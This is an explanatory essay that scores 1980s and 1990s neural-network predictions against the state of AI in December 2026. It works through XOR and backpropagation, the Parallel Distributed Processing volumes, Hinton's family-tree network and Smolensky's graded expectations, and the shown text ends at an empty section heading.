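# How well the neural network predictions of the 1980s and 1990s held up

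## Neural networks, their rivals and the outcome to be scored

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It learns a task from examples by changing those strengths, so nobody has to write rules for the task. In the 1980s and 1990s, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists argued over whether such networks could lead to general intelligence, roughly the ability to handle the whole range of mental tasks that people handle. Many of them published predictions about what networks would or would not do.

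Connectionism is the programme of explaining or building intelligence with networks of this kind. Its rival, symbolic AI, held that intelligence comes from explicit rules applied to structured symbols. Symbolic AI led the field in 1980. By December 2026 the most capable AI systems were neural networks. But the participants made many separate predictions, so a person who backed symbolic AI could still be right about a good deal.

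### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network has three kinds of units, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains. Input units hold the data, output units hold the answer, and hidden units sit between them in one or more layers. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number giving its strength, and everything the network has learned is stored in these weights. A unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and becomes active if the total is large enough.

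The standard small example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR is the two-bit case of parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is awkward because changing any one bit changes the answer, so the most similar inputs need different outputs.

No network with only input and output units can compute XOR. Such a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its output turns on when the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold θ. The input 00 gives a sum of 0 and must leave the output off, so θ is at least 0. The inputs 10 and 01 must each turn the output on, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than θ. Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ is not negative, so the input 11 also turns the output on, when XOR requires it to be off.

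Adding one hidden unit removes the difficulty. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) give an example of such a network in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. Each input connects to both the hidden unit and the output unit with weight +1, and the hidden unit connects to the output unit with weight −2. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

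| Inputs | Total into hidden unit | Hidden unit | Total into output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | off | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | off | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | off | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit detects whether both inputs are on, which neither input indicates by itself, and the output unit can use the result as if it were a third input.

Rumelhart and his co-authors picked those weights by hand. Having the network find them is harder. Gradient descent starts from small random weights, then repeatedly measures the error (the squared difference between the actual and the desired output, summed over the examples) and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Without hidden units, the error surface is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the bottom. Hidden units complicate this in two ways. The examples give the right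 answer only for the output unit, so it is unclear how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. The surface may also have local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves, although a better setting exists elsewhere.

Backpropagation deals with the question of blame. It needs units that respond smoothly, so the on-off threshold gives way to an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the unit's total input. For an output unit with activity o and target t, the error signal is

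(t − o) × o(1 − o).

For a hidden unit with activity h, the signal is h(1 − h) times the sum of the signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connection's weight. Each weight then changes by the product of a small constant (the learning rate), the receiving unit's signal and the sending unit's activity.

Here is a single step with invented numbers. Suppose the input is 11, the hidden unit's activity is 0.6, the output is 0.7, the weight between them is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. The target is 0.1, because the authors used 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, which the curve never quite reaches. The output's error signal is (0.1 − 0.7) × 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.126, so the weight from the hidden unit falls by 0.5 × 0.126 × 0.6, about 0.038. The hidden unit's signal is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × (−0.126), about −0.015, so the two weights from the inputs to the hidden unit fall by about 0.008 each.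 In a deeper network, the same arithmetic continues backward, layer by layer. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one, which makes the method practical for networks with very many weights.

In one reported run, the network reached a solution to XOR after 558 sweeps through the four patterns. The weights were −6.4 from each input to the hidden unit, −4.2 from each input to the output, and −9.4 from the hidden unit to the output. Each unit also had a bias, a learnable constant added to its total, which was 2.2 for the hidden unit and 6.3 for the output. Putting these numbers through the curve gives outputs of about 0.10 for 00, 0.88 for 01 and 10, and 0.11 for 11. The hidden unit comes on when *neither* input is on, so the solution is a kind of mirror image of the hand-built one. No one had suggested a "neither" detector. The network learned what its hidden unit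 should stand for, and this was a large part of the method's appeal.

Local minima turned out to be rare on this problem. In hundreds of XOR runs, learning got stuck in one only twice. Both cases involved a version with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output, and the stuck network output 0.5, halfway between the two possible answers, for two of the four patterns. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that extra hidden units sped up learning, which took about 245 presentations with two hidden units and about 120 with 32. Because XOR has only four possible inputs, it was unclear in 1986 whether such results would carry over to networks of a useful size. By 1988 prominent critics were arguing that they would not.

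### Why symbolic AI led in 1980

A symbolic program of the period might contain a rule such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", along with several hundred others and a procedure for chaining them together. A person could read the rules, correct them, and ask which ones had led to a given conclusion. *Between the Booms*, a history of the field in Communications of the ACM, reports that people in the 1980s used "expert system" for almost anything that automated a complex process with encoded rules. Researchers took a similar approach to language. "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" look alike but have different grammar, and researchers usually concluded that a program could tell them apart only if somebody had first told it that fruit flies exist and time flies do not.

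Symbolic AI was ahead for several reasons. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, had made the idea that brains and computers are both symbol-processing machines central to the field. Psychologists had adopted the same idea, and Thomas and McClelland's *Connectionist Models of Cognition* describes the step-by-step digital computer as the dominant metaphor in the cognitive psychology of the 1970s. Symbolic AI had also produced programs for theorem proving, heuristic search and expert advice, which attracted start-up companies and a great deal of public money in the 1980s. Neural networks had few comparable results, because hardly anyone in AI knew of a good way to train hidden layers. Given the evidence generally available in 1980, it was reasonable to favor symbolic AI.

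Neural networks had been famous once before. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron with US military money. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, and its learning rule was mathematically guaranteed to find weights that solved a task if any existed. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could not do, with parity among the main examples. They also pointed out, as Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge, that hidden units lift the restriction, and that no learning rule with a comparable guarantee existed for networks that had them. Interest faded, Rosenblatt died in 1971, and by the 1980s AI textbooks had stopped discussing networks. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History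 of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, objects to the usual version of this story. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa were training networks with many layers in Soviet Ukraine from 1965, Shun-Ichi Amari proposed gradient descent for such networks in Japan in 1967, and Seppo Linnainmaa published the algorithm behind backpropagation in 1970. Schmidhuber is a participant in these disputes and admits to an apparent conflict of interest, but the publications exist. They suggest that network research seemed to lapse in the 1970s partly because English-speaking AI researchers had not read this work.

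The revival is conventionally dated to 1986, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and a group of collaborators published the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP). The XOR network comes from the eighth chapter, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, which had circulated as a technical report since September 1985. Their *Nature* paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), presented the method to a wider scientific audience. They were not the first to find it, and they note in the PDP chapter that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently reached similar schemes. The chapter's contribution was a series of demonstrations that hidden units trained this way come to represent something useful. Other chapters modelled human abilities, such as learning the past tenses of English verbs, so the volumes appealed to psychologists and philosophers as much as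 to engineers. Thomas and McClelland divide neural network research into three ages and place PDP at the centre of the second.

### From 1986 to the large language model

Neural network research boomed in the late 1980s. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, progressing from noise through something like babble. The conference now known as NeurIPS began the same year. Bell Labs started work on reading handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using samples from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the company NCR built the result into its check-reading machines. The journalist Cade Metz reports that the system Yann LeCun developed at Bell Labs was at one point reading more than a tenth of all checks deposited in the United States.

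The decline is harder to date. Computer science students in the mid-1990s encountered neural networks as something new and exciting, according to Communications of the ACM, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave them one of the 27 chapters in the textbook that became standard after 1995. But networks did badly on larger and more complex images with the data and computers of the time, and researchers drifted away. A graduate student who took a Princeton lecture course in the autumn of 2008 came away with the impression that networks were a backwater, as the student later recalled in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

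Symbolic AI did not benefit from this. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and was still falling after the market for expert systems had collapsed, until about 1999. A third approach, statistical methods, took over much of the field. Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks (diagrams of probabilities, unrelated to neural networks) in 1988. IBM's speech researchers had meanwhile given up on encoding linguistic knowledge and instead estimated the probabilities of word sequences from large collections of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from the company's antitrust defence. Someone scoring the debate in 2000 could reasonably have marked down both symbolic AI and neural networks.

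The field turned to neural networks when more data and better hardware became available. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li's group released ImageNet, a set of 14 million labelled photographs, and from 2010 it ran a yearly contest on 1.4 million of them in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines, a statistical method, won the first two rounds. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network, later known as AlexNet, that placed the right label among its five best guesses 85 percent of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous winner. Schmidhuber points out that his own group's network, DanNet, had been winning smaller image contests since May 2011, so 2012 is when most of the field noticed. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet's architecture differed little from that of LeCun's 1998 document reader except in size. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million adjustable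 weights, compared with seven layers and 60,000 weights in the earlier network. Its makers trained it on two graphics cards made for video games.

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design in which every position in a text can draw directly on every other position through attention, a mechanism taken from earlier work on machine translation. The design ran efficiently on chips that perform many calculations at once. It became the basis of the large language model, a very large neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text and then to carry out tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 how much a network could learn from prediction alone, and ChatGPT made such a model available to the general public in November 2022. These systems still learn by gradient descent, using backpropagation to compute the gradients, as the XOR network did.

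### The position in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's large language model. The hypothesis, from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a known estimate, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted it. Sutherland (2026), at MIT, recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*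 that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without an error.

How much of this to credit to the network is open to question. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result also complicates the comparison between the two old programmes, because a network helped to find the proof, but Lean, which works purely by applying explicit rules to structured symbols, established that it was right.

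Performance on paid work is a broader but cruder measure. The Remote Labor Index is the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That is a steep rise in thirteen months, but the agent still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

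The research group Epoch AI has tested where models fall short by giving them tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two leading models averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models a month later, including the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results, and none met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

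In the same month, a network helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and the best models failed to plan a research project to a small institute's satisfaction. The ability to check the work automatically helps explain the difference. A proof in Lean either passes or fails, so a system can keep trying until it passes. Research plans have no such check, so someone needs the judgement to recognise that a first draft is dull.

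### Two outcomes that need separate verdicts

"Were the connectionists right?" combines two questions. One is whether neural networks became the leading route to general AI, and it is settled that they did. In 2022 Schmidhuber already described modern AI as dominated by neural networks, and by the end of 2026 every system with a serious claim to broad competence had a trained network at its core. This does not imply that networks will achieve general AI, or that they work without help from symbolic tools.

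The other question is whether networks have reached general intelligence, and informed people disagree. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the engineering newsletter Latent Space reported that the company's co-founder Greg Brockman said artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. The model had just scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to the software company MindStudio, the team behind the test regarded the result as a real step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, settled on "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI" for Claude Fable 5.2.

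Much of this disagreement is about the definition of general intelligence. If it means doing better than an average person on most problems that fit on a page, there is a good case that networks have it. If it means meeting a competent professional's standard across a whole job, Epoch's results count against that claim. A forecast that networks would remain a sideshow can therefore be scored clearly, but a forecast that they would never be truly intelligent often can't be, unless the forecaster also said what would have changed their mind.

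### Kinds of claim, and the verdicts

The predictions of the period fall into four kinds, and each kind needs different evidence.

A possibility claim says that networks can, or cannot, ever do something, such as learn the grammar of a human language from examples alone. A single clear success refutes a "cannot" claim, but only a mathematical argument like the one about XOR can prove it, because a larger network might later succeed. A "can" claim is hard to refute because its supporters can always ask for more time.

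A method claim predicts which technique or design will succeed, such as "Future networks will still learn by gradient descent". These are often the most informative forecasts to score, since a person can be right that machines will one day understand speech but wrong about how.

A timing claim is a prediction of when something will happen. Hong and colleagues mention a recent one by Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch who tried to automate his own job, saw AI fail at every task, and predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Few people in the 1980s gave dates, perhaps because a dated prediction is easy to score.

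An explanation claim is about what we could or could not learn about the human mind from a working network. One example is the claim that a network which forms past tenses correctly thereby shows how children do it. Performance alone cannot settle such a claim, because a language model might write faultless English without explaining how children learn it. The success of networks at producing language therefore does not refute a critic who said only that they would fail to *explain* it.

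Each forecast gets one of five verdicts, based on the facts as of December 2026. "Right" and "wrong" have their ordinary meaning. "Partly right" is for a claim that was right in some parts and wrong in others, or that came true in a noticeably weaker form than its author stated. "Undecided" is for a claim that was clear enough but for which the facts are not in, or for which the answer depends on a disputed definition. "Too vague to score" is for statements that no observation could have counted against. Choosing between the last two sometimes takes judgement, and a helpful test is whether two people who disagreed about the forecast could have agreed in advance on what would settle a bet. The verdicts ignore the quality of the forecaster's reasoning, which is worth assessing only after the forecasts are scored.

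All of this applies to what people wrote at the time, including their qualifications. The perceptron episode shows why the original wording matters. In the familiar retelling, Minsky and Papert proved that neural networks were a dead end. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how that reading took hold and argues that it owed a good deal to symbolic AI's need to establish itself as the legitimate approach. People rewrote the story again when networks came back in the late 1980s. Papert complained in his essay *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert site, that the standard history had given him a role in a fairy tale.

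The retelling would be scored "wrong", although the theorem that networks without hidden units cannot compute parity is permanently right, for the reason given above in the case of two bits. The book also offers an intuition that extending the work to many layers would prove "sterile", and remarks that someone ought to check. That intuition was a forecast and should be scored separately. A scorer who works from the retelling misses these distinctions and will probably favour whoever told the story last.

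The same thing happens to claims on the other side. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that local minima were "irrelevant in a wide variety of learning tasks". Without the last seven words, a defensible report of experiments becomes a reckless claim about all networks. Ho's forecast is recent, but it has already become a little less clear in the retelling. In Hong and colleagues' version, it is unclear whether AI has to succeed at one of Ho's tasks or all of them by the end of the decade.

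Memory is even less reliable. In a comment on the Understanding AI article, a reader with more than thirty years in symbolic AI admits they never thought neural networks could do anything beyond character recognition. That opinion was surely common, but the comment was written with hindsight, and nobody can now establish how confident the writer was in 1990 or what they would have accepted as a counterexample.

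## What the connectionists themselves expected

The people who revived neural networks in the 1980s wrote down many of their expectations. In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) describe themselves as psychologists first, and many of their predictions are about the human mind. But they also saw themselves as studying "architectures for computation and methods for artificial intelligence", so it is fair to ask how well their ideas served people who wanted to build intelligent machines. Hinton, Sejnowski and Paul Smolensky, a physicist who became a cognitive scientist, all contributed chapters, and each also recorded his own expectations.

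### The argument from the brain

*The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, opens the first volume by asking what makes people smarter than machines. AI researchers usually answered that machines only lacked the right program. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton accepted that as part of the answer, but thought the brain also had a better basic design for tasks in which many considerations matter at once. Their example is McClelland reaching for a clock-radio knob on a cluttered desk. The coffee mug, the computer terminal, the shape of the knob and the structure of his arm all limited the movement, and his hand arrived upside down, in a grip that satisfied all these constraints. A serial machine, which does one thing at a time, needs more time for each extra consideration, while people often get faster when they have more information.

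The connectionists took the brain as proof that some arrangement of slow, simple parts can think. Rumelhart and McClelland used timing to work out what kind. A neuron's basic operation takes milliseconds, perhaps tens of milliseconds, about a million times longer than that of a computer of the period. Yet people manage most acts of perception and much of language in a few hundred milliseconds, which is enough time for only about 100 steps in a row. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman called this the 100-step program constraint. A single step probably achieves no more than one computer instruction does, and nobody can write an interesting program with 100 instructions, so the brain must do an enormous number of things at once. Neurons can also exchange only a few bits per second, too few for elaborate symbolic messages, so Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that the brain's knowledge is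 stored in its connections, as in their networks.

This is a strong argument against step-by-step programs as models of quick perception, but a weaker one about how to build machines. A computer's parts are fast, so the 100-step limit does not apply to it, and the brain's success does not show which of its features matter. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their models were "at best coarse approximations" of real neurons. Most cortical neurons either excite or inhibit their neighbours, while a unit in their networks could do both. Computers did end up needing parallelism, but because training a large network takes a vast number of multiplications, most of them independent, and a chip that does many at once finishes far sooner.

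### Ten statements from the fourth chapter

In the fourth chapter of the first volume, a reply to critics, Rumelhart and McClelland make many claims. Most are about the brain, and the majority of those are still undecided because neuroscientists do not agree on how the cortex computes. The table instead scores them as claims about machines, except for the one about rats, which only makes sense as an explanation.

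| Statement of 1986 | Kind of claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The "massive scale" of the brain's parallelism may give it "its amazing power" | Method | Right |
| Simple, gradual changes to connections make powerful learning procedures | Method | Right |
| Understanding language takes a mechanism that weighs many interdependent constraints at once | Method | Right |
| There are "no principled reasons" why networks cannot extend to higher thought | Possibility | Right |
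| Long reasoning will not happen in "a single settling" of a network | Method | Right |
| High-level programming languages that keep the character of parallel networks will come along | Method | Partly right |
| One system "calling" another as a subroutine is a poor picture | Method | Partly right |
| Relaxation is "the dominant mode of computation" | Method | Wrong |
| Wide connectivity "leads to shallow networks" | Method | Wrong |
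| More cortex, together with culture, makes people smarter than rats | Explanation | Undecided |

Rumelhart and McClelland made the statement about language in answer to the complaint that networks could not handle clauses nested inside clauses. They replied that people can't either, beyond a point, and offered "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" as evidence. They thought the hard part of understanding a sentence was using knowledge of the world to settle its grammar. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, give the example "The birdwatcher saw the bird with binoculars", in which readers assume the birdwatcher was looking through the binoculars. If the two nouns are swapped, the grammar equally allows the bird to have the binoculars, but readers still assume they are the birdwatcher's because of what they know about birds. Language models routinely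 handle such sentences by letting every word in the context influence the interpretation. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland had a small model of this kind and conceded that the challenge had "not yet been fully met".

The forecast about programming languages was at least partly right. Engineers now describe networks in software libraries such as PyTorch, which compute the gradients automatically, and this matches the forecast fairly well. The connectionists who made it also hoped that such languages would free theories of the mind from the habits of serial programming, but it is much harder to show that this happened.

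### More cortex and more culture

Critics had asked why people are so much smarter than rats if both are networks. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that people have far more cortex, especially in areas not devoted to input or output, and that the extra cortex is in the right places. Their main example was the angular gyrus, a region involved in connecting words to meanings, which they believed chimpanzees lack. Its internal structure looked much like that of other cortex, so they thought the difference might lie mainly in which connections it could form. The other half of their answer was culture, because people grow up among other people and with tools for organizing thought that earlier generations invented.

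Nobody has settled this for animals, but something like the first half turned out to be true of machines. GPT-3 had much the same design as its predecessor GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many weights, and it could pick up many tasks that GPT-2 could not from a few examples in its input. *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (Wright, 2026) reports a further jump on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes or feels. The psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 answered 40 percent of the classic questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 95 percent. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or design, so size alone may not explain the improvement.

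The authors thought of culture as a set of aids, such as pencil and paper, that a network could learn to use. They did not describe culture as the training material itself, which it is for a language model. Nearly everything such a model has learned by the end of its first stage of training comes from text that people wrote for one another.

### Long reasoning as a series of short passes

*Schemata and Sequential Thought*, a chapter of the second volume by Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton, bases its account of reasoning on relaxation, also called settling. In a network with connections running in both directions, units adjust one another until the pattern of activity stops changing, and that stable pattern is the network's interpretation of its input. Rumelhart and his colleagues guessed that settling takes a few tenths of a second and that the result lasts about half a second.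 Recognizing a face could then be a single settling, but anything that takes several seconds must be a series of them.

Once a network has settled, it won't move on to the next thought unless its input changes. The authors suggested several ways this could happen. The network might act, which changes the world and therefore the input. A second network might predict what an action would lead to, and the prediction could stand in for the real result. They built such a pair that could play tic-tac-toe "in its head". Finally, a single network might talk to itself, using one model to "produce and react to imagined linguistic inputs".

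They also asked how a system that settles, rather than applying logical rules, could do mathematics. They answered that people turn hard problems into a chain of easy ones by writing things down. Few people can see the answer to 343 × 822 at a glance, but anyone who has learned the method can see that 3 times 2 is 6, write the 6 in the right-hand column, and look again to see what comes next. Each step is pattern recognition, and writing down the results means the person doesn't have to remember them.

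A language model that reasons at length works in a very similar way. Each pass through the network produces one word or piece of a word, which the program adds to the text before the next pass. Intermediate results stay in the text, where later passes can use them. According to Wright, this "chain of thought" first appeared as a by-product of training, and engineers then refined it deliberately, so they probably did not get the idea from the 1986 chapter. The chapter still contains one of the best forecasts in the two volumes, because it describes in some detail a mechanism that works.

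### Settling, depth and subroutines

Rumelhart and McClelland were wrong about what happens in each pass. They wanted readers to think of the brain as settling into a solution rather than calculating one, though they conceded that no specific finding in neuroscience compelled this view. Several of the volumes' main models worked this way, including Hinton and Sejnowski's Boltzmann machine, a network of on-off units with an element of chance.

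There was already a serious objection to the idea that neurons settle on an answer through rounds of mutual adjustment. The vision scientist David Marr had calculated that a neuron needs at least 50 milliseconds to signal a quantity with even modest accuracy. Four rounds would therefore take 200 milliseconds, about as long as the brain has to see an object. Sejnowski (1987), in *Open Questions About Computation in Cerebral Cortex*, replied that neurons might signal by their probability of firing within a very short interval. A round would then take 3 to 5 milliseconds, so 40 or more would fit in the same time. He also suggested, as a compromise, that the brain recognizes familiar objects in a single pass and settles only when the object is new or complicated.

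The artificial networks that succeeded mostly use a single pass. AlexNet computed each of its layers once, and a transformer does the same for each piece of text. Among widely used methods, the closest to relaxation is image generation that starts from random noise and cleans it up over many rounds. Relaxation is therefore one technique among several, so it was wrong to call it dominant, and Sejnowski's range of strategies has held up better.

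Rumelhart and McClelland based the claim about shallow networks on arithmetic. If every cortical neuron connects to 1,000 others, a signal can reach up to 1,000 neurons in one step, a million in two, a billion in three and a trillion in four. The chapter estimates that the brain has between 10 billion and 100 billion neurons, so they concluded that any two cortical neurons are at most four connections apart. Real connections overlap a great deal, which would raise the number a little, but the bigger problem is that a short route between two units does not mean a useful computation needs only a few steps. GPT-3 is extremely wide, with each unit taking input from thousands of others, yet it has 96 layers. That is close to the 100 steps that Rumelhart and McClelland allowed the brain, though the match is loose because each layer involves several operations.

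Rumelhart and McClelland doubted that the brain uses subroutines because of studies of patients with brain damage. The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria had found that many regions contribute to every complex ability and that even the frontal lobes are not strictly necessary for control. Rumelhart and McClelland inferred that subsystems influence one another continuously rather than calling one another. This is about right for the inside of a trained network, where nothing resembles one routine calling another and waiting for the result. But the AI systems of 2026 also call search engines, calculators and proof checkers, just as programs call subroutines.

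### A network that learned two family trees

The closest thing to a language model in this early work is a very small network. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, gives the fullest account of it, and Rumelhart and colleagues used it as a main example in their *Nature* paper. Hinton invented two families, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and identical structures. Every fact about them has three terms, such as "Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer". With 12 relationships, from father to niece, there are 104 facts. The network receives the first two terms and has to supply the third:

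1. One of 24 input units comes on for the person, and one of 12 comes on for the relationship. These units carry no hints, because Colin's unit is no more like his sister's than like a stranger's.
2. The person units feed a group of six hidden units and the relationship units feed another six. Each group learns to represent its term as a pattern of activity.
3. Both groups feed 12 central units, which combine information about the person with information about the relationship.
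4. The central units feed another six units, which represent features of the answer.
5. Those six feed 24 output units, one for each person. For Colin's aunts, the units for Jennifer and Margaret should both come on.

If every unit in one group connects to every unit in the next, the network has 576 weights and 54 biases. Hinton trained it with backpropagation on 100 of the facts, which it learned almost perfectly after 573 sweeps. To see the result more clearly, he also ran 1,500 sweeps in which he shrank every weight by 0.2 percent after each change, so that only useful weights stayed large.

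The hidden units had learned sensible features that nobody had given them. One distinguished English people from Italians. Another represented a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third represented the person's branch of the family. None of the six person units represented sex, which was unnecessary because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), and one of the relationship units represented that. Features like these let the network make what Hinton called micro-inferences. For example, if the person is old and the relationship is "husband", the answer is probably old too, and this regularity helps with many facts.

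Hinton tested the network on the remaining four facts. He ran the procedure twice from different random weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. A method that looked only for direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have done badly, because the person in each test question had appeared in training only with other answers. Still, the two runs produced only eight test answers, and the same design generalizes poorly when many more facts are missing. Hinton claimed only to show "at least one way of doing it", and he regretted that there was no general theory of how a set of examples ought to generalize.

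Today's language models share the core of this design. They turn each word or piece of a word into a learned pattern of activity, let the patterns interact in hidden layers, and use the result to score every possible next item. They learn the patterns and the interactions together by backpropagating their prediction errors.

The differences are also large. The family-tree network accepts exactly two terms in fixed positions, so it cannot read a sentence. It has separate units for a person in a question and the same person in an answer, and nothing marks them as the same person. It learned from tidy facts that Hinton had prepared, whereas language models learn mostly from ordinary text. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, nearly 300 million times as many.

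In a footnote to the paper, Hinton observed that real words are harder than names in a family tree because many of them, like "bank", are ambiguous. He predicted that a network would therefore have to use the whole phrase or sentence to work out what each word means. He was right about the method, since attention in a transformer uses the surrounding words to interpret each one.

### How much Hinton foresaw

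In 1983 the journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton for *The Wilson Quarterly*, and in June 2026 he published an account of what he had failed to understand. Wright remembers Hinton's enthusiasm for "massive parallelism" and a general case for machines modelled on the brain. Wright assumed, as most people in AI did, that somebody would have to build the connection between words and meanings into the machine. Language models instead start with nothing like a dictionary and develop their own representation of meaning while learning to predict text. Wright doubts that even Hinton had "gotten the whole picture" in 1983, and thinks the power of language models was only vaguely implicit in Hinton's approach.

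Wright is recalling a single conversation from more than 40 years ago. When it took place, Hinton had begun working on the Boltzmann machine, in 1982, and the family-tree network was still two years away. By 1986 Hinton clearly understood the point that Wright says he himself had backwards. Hinton deliberately removed every clue to the meaning of the terms, and the network learned the meanings from how the terms occurred together. The 1986 paper doesn't suggest that ordinary text could supply the examples, or that learning to predict text would also teach a network to write computer code and reason.

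The 1986 paper is about completing propositions, but in a 2012 lecture Hinton presented its two family trees under the title *Learning to predict the next word*. The title is reasonable, since the task is to supply the third term from the first two, but it makes the network sound more like a language model than it did at the time.

Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*, reports a talk in which Hinton called it a "little language model" and said he had introduced it as a theory of how people learn what words mean. The 1986 text bears this out in part. It begins with two rival theories, one in which a concept is a set of features and one in which it is defined by its relations to other concepts, and the network combines them by learning features from relations. But in the same paper Hinton called backpropagation "highly implausible" as a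 model of learning in real neural networks. He was proposing that brains might find representations of this sort, without claiming to know how. According to Buntz, he now holds that people understand language "in much the same way" as large language models do. That is a much bolder explanation claim, and it is undecided. (The article also gives the old network around 1,000 weights, a good deal more than its layers add up to.)

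### Smolensky's graded expectations

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, published two years after the PDP volumes, Smolensky (1988) tried to state a general programme for the field, which he called the subsymbolic paradigm. Symbolic AI uses a symbol to stand for a concept such as "coffee", whereas Smolensky's networks represent a concept as a pattern across many units, each standing for something finer than any concept people consciously use. The units follow numerical equations, not rules about concepts, but when many units together satisfy many weak constraints, the overall behaviour can look as if it follows rules. Symbolic theories would then be useful approximations, just as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum theory. Rumelhart and McClelland credit this comparison to Smolensky.

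Smolensky did something unusual for the period and attached a degree of confidence to each of his expectations. Five of them show the range.

| Expectation | Confidence in 1988 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks have enough power for high-level cognitive tasks | "Far from clear" | Too vague to score |
| They will contribute lasting ideas to cognitive science | "Very likely" | Right |
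| They will do at least as much as symbolic models to explain higher-level human performance | "Very likely" | Undecided |
| They will bring the greatest progress in millennia on the mind/body problem | "Likely" | Too vague to score |
| They will lead to fairly general-purpose, self-programming, massively parallel analog computers | "A reasonable chance" | Partly right |

Rogers and McClelland trace many current disputes in cognitive science back to the PDP volumes, which supports the claim about lasting ideas, even allowing for McClelland's stake in them. The expectation about computers is the most impressive. Large networks are general-purpose and massively parallel, and they are self-programming in Smolensky's sense, because they tune their own weights. But they run almost entirely on digital chips, and they have not challenged the standard theory of what computers can compute, as Smolensky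 thought they might.

He was least confident about the question that later events have answered most clearly, which was whether networks could perform high-level thought at all. He called the answer "far from clear", which is compatible with any outcome and so can't be counted as a successful forecast. It does show that a leading advocate was unwilling to commit himself in 1988. He also wrote of "serious obstacles" to reaching high-level thought. One was how to represent structured sentences, for which he was developing a mathematical scheme called tensor products.

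### Text, a single network, and a date

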